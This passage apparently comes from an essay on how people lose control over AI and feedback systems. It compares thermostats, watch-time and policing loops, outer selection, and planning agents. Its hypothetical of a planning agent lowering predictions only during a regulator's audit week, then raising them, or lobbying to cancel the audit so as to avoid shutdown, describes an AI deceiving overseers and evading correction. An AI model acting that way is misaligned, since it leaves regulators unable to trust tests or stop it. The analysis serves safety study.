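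*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes three ways people can lose the ability to make such changes, using distinctions Bales drew in 2024. Under domination, AI systems actively exercise power over people. Under incapacitation, they undermine people's power to get what they want. Under disenfranchisement, they play the key role in deciding humanity's future. Domination suggests an agent, but a process like Critch's could incapacitate or disenfranchise people without having a goal.

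The table gives answers for typical cases. In the outer selection row, a platform tries many training settings and keeps those with the lowest prediction error after deployment.

| System | Size of effect | How bad the end state is | Width of basin | Gets round new obstacles? | Can people stop or retarget it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | One building | Harmless at a sensible setting | Any temperature the heating can correct | No | Yes, with a dial |
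| Watch-time loop | The video's whole audience | Depends on what the extra viewing replaces | Every starting prediction | No | Yes, by changing the ranking or the penalty |
| Policing loop | A city's patrols | Bad, if one area gets them all | Nearly any set of past records, given enough time | No | Yes, if someone notices the distortion |
| Retraining under outer selection | All the platform's users | Possibly worse, if predictable users are worse off | Many combinations of settings | Sometimes, by trial and error | Yes, but the selection rule may need changing too |
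| Planning agent | Whatever its actions can reach | Depends on its goal | Wide, if it can adapt its plan | Yes, and it can prepare for them | Perhaps not, if it expects the attempt and resists |

The policing loop is a more urgent problem than a thermostat, and probably more urgent than the watch-time loop, although none of the three plans ahead. A planning agent with a harmless goal and little power could be less of a concern than any of them. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that refusing to hand decisions to well-aligned AI could be a serious mistake, because such systems might carry out people's wishes better than people do.

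Outer selection needs scrutiny because it can get round an obstacle without foresight. In the earlier case where watch times were hardest to predict at 20 minutes, a platform that compared penalties across countries would choose a negative one, which moved the prediction to 40. Suppose a regulator bans negative penalties, but the platform also tries different ways of cleaning its data, one of which removes short visits, raising the recorded mean by a third. The prediction again settles at 40, and the error on the complete records again falls from 500 to 200, so the platform keeps that method. The selection rule favours anything with the same effect as the negative penalty, so the platform can get round the ban without anyone intending to.

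In the hidden-incentive experiments, learners sacrificed immediate reward under population-based training, which shows that selection of this kind can change behaviour. But it can only produce a workaround that is among the variants tried. A regulator would remove the source of the problem, whichever settings the platform tried, by requiring it to judge them without using the results of deployment.

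### What foresight adds

A system with foresight can treat a correction as an obstacle before anyone makes it. Suppose a regulator announces that it will shut down the video platform's prediction system if visitors average more than 18 minutes of viewing during an audit week. The retraining loop has no foresight, so it still predicts 20 minutes, visitors watch for 20 minutes, and the regulator shuts the system down.

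A planning agent that wanted as much viewing as possible over the year would have a reason to behave differently. It could predict 16 for one week, so that visitors watched for exactly 18 minutes and the regulator saw a system that complied, then raise its predictions again after the audit. It could also increase viewing in ways the audit didn't measure, or try to persuade the regulator to cancel the audit. The agent wouldn't need to value its own survival to do this, because being shut down would reduce viewing.

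A planner that gave priority to the regulator's decisions, or that had no goal beyond the present week, would have no such reason to cheat. But while people can usually test a loop that has no foresight by watching how it behaves, this is less reliable for a planner that knows about the test, because its behaviour may be part of its plan.

A process without a goal can also benefit from its participants' foresight. In Critch's third story, nobody plans the automation of the whole economy, but each company can plan how to avoid a strict regulator, and each government can foresee what it will lose if companies leave. Automation driven by competitive pressure therefore continues despite obstacles, much as it would if an agent were pursuing it. The same could happen with the watch-time loop if the platform's managers made money from the extra viewing, because they would have a reason to fight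 any rule that reduced it. Checking whether a loop's code plans ahead is not enough if people or AI systems with a stake in the loop can do the planning.

### What aiming for stability removes and leaves

A developer can keep foresight out of a predictor by aiming for performative stability instead of performative optimality. The developer then rewards the model only for fitting the data its deployment produces, not for making those data easier to predict. This removes the incentive to exaggerate the chance of a bank run.

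The model still influences people, and when several predictions are stable, the stability requirement doesn't favour the one that is best for them. A stable model can also be accurate but harmful, such as a survival model that leads a hospital to withhold useful treatment.

Stability also doesn't prevent outer selection. If a company compares several stable models by their errors after deployment, it may still choose the one that makes its users most predictable.

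Stability can make an unwanted effect look like a success. Once the watch-time loop reaches 20, the prediction matches the data every time the platform checks it. If the platform reduced the influence of predictions on the ranking, the new, lower prediction would be just as stable, so the platform would need a reason other than stability to make the change.
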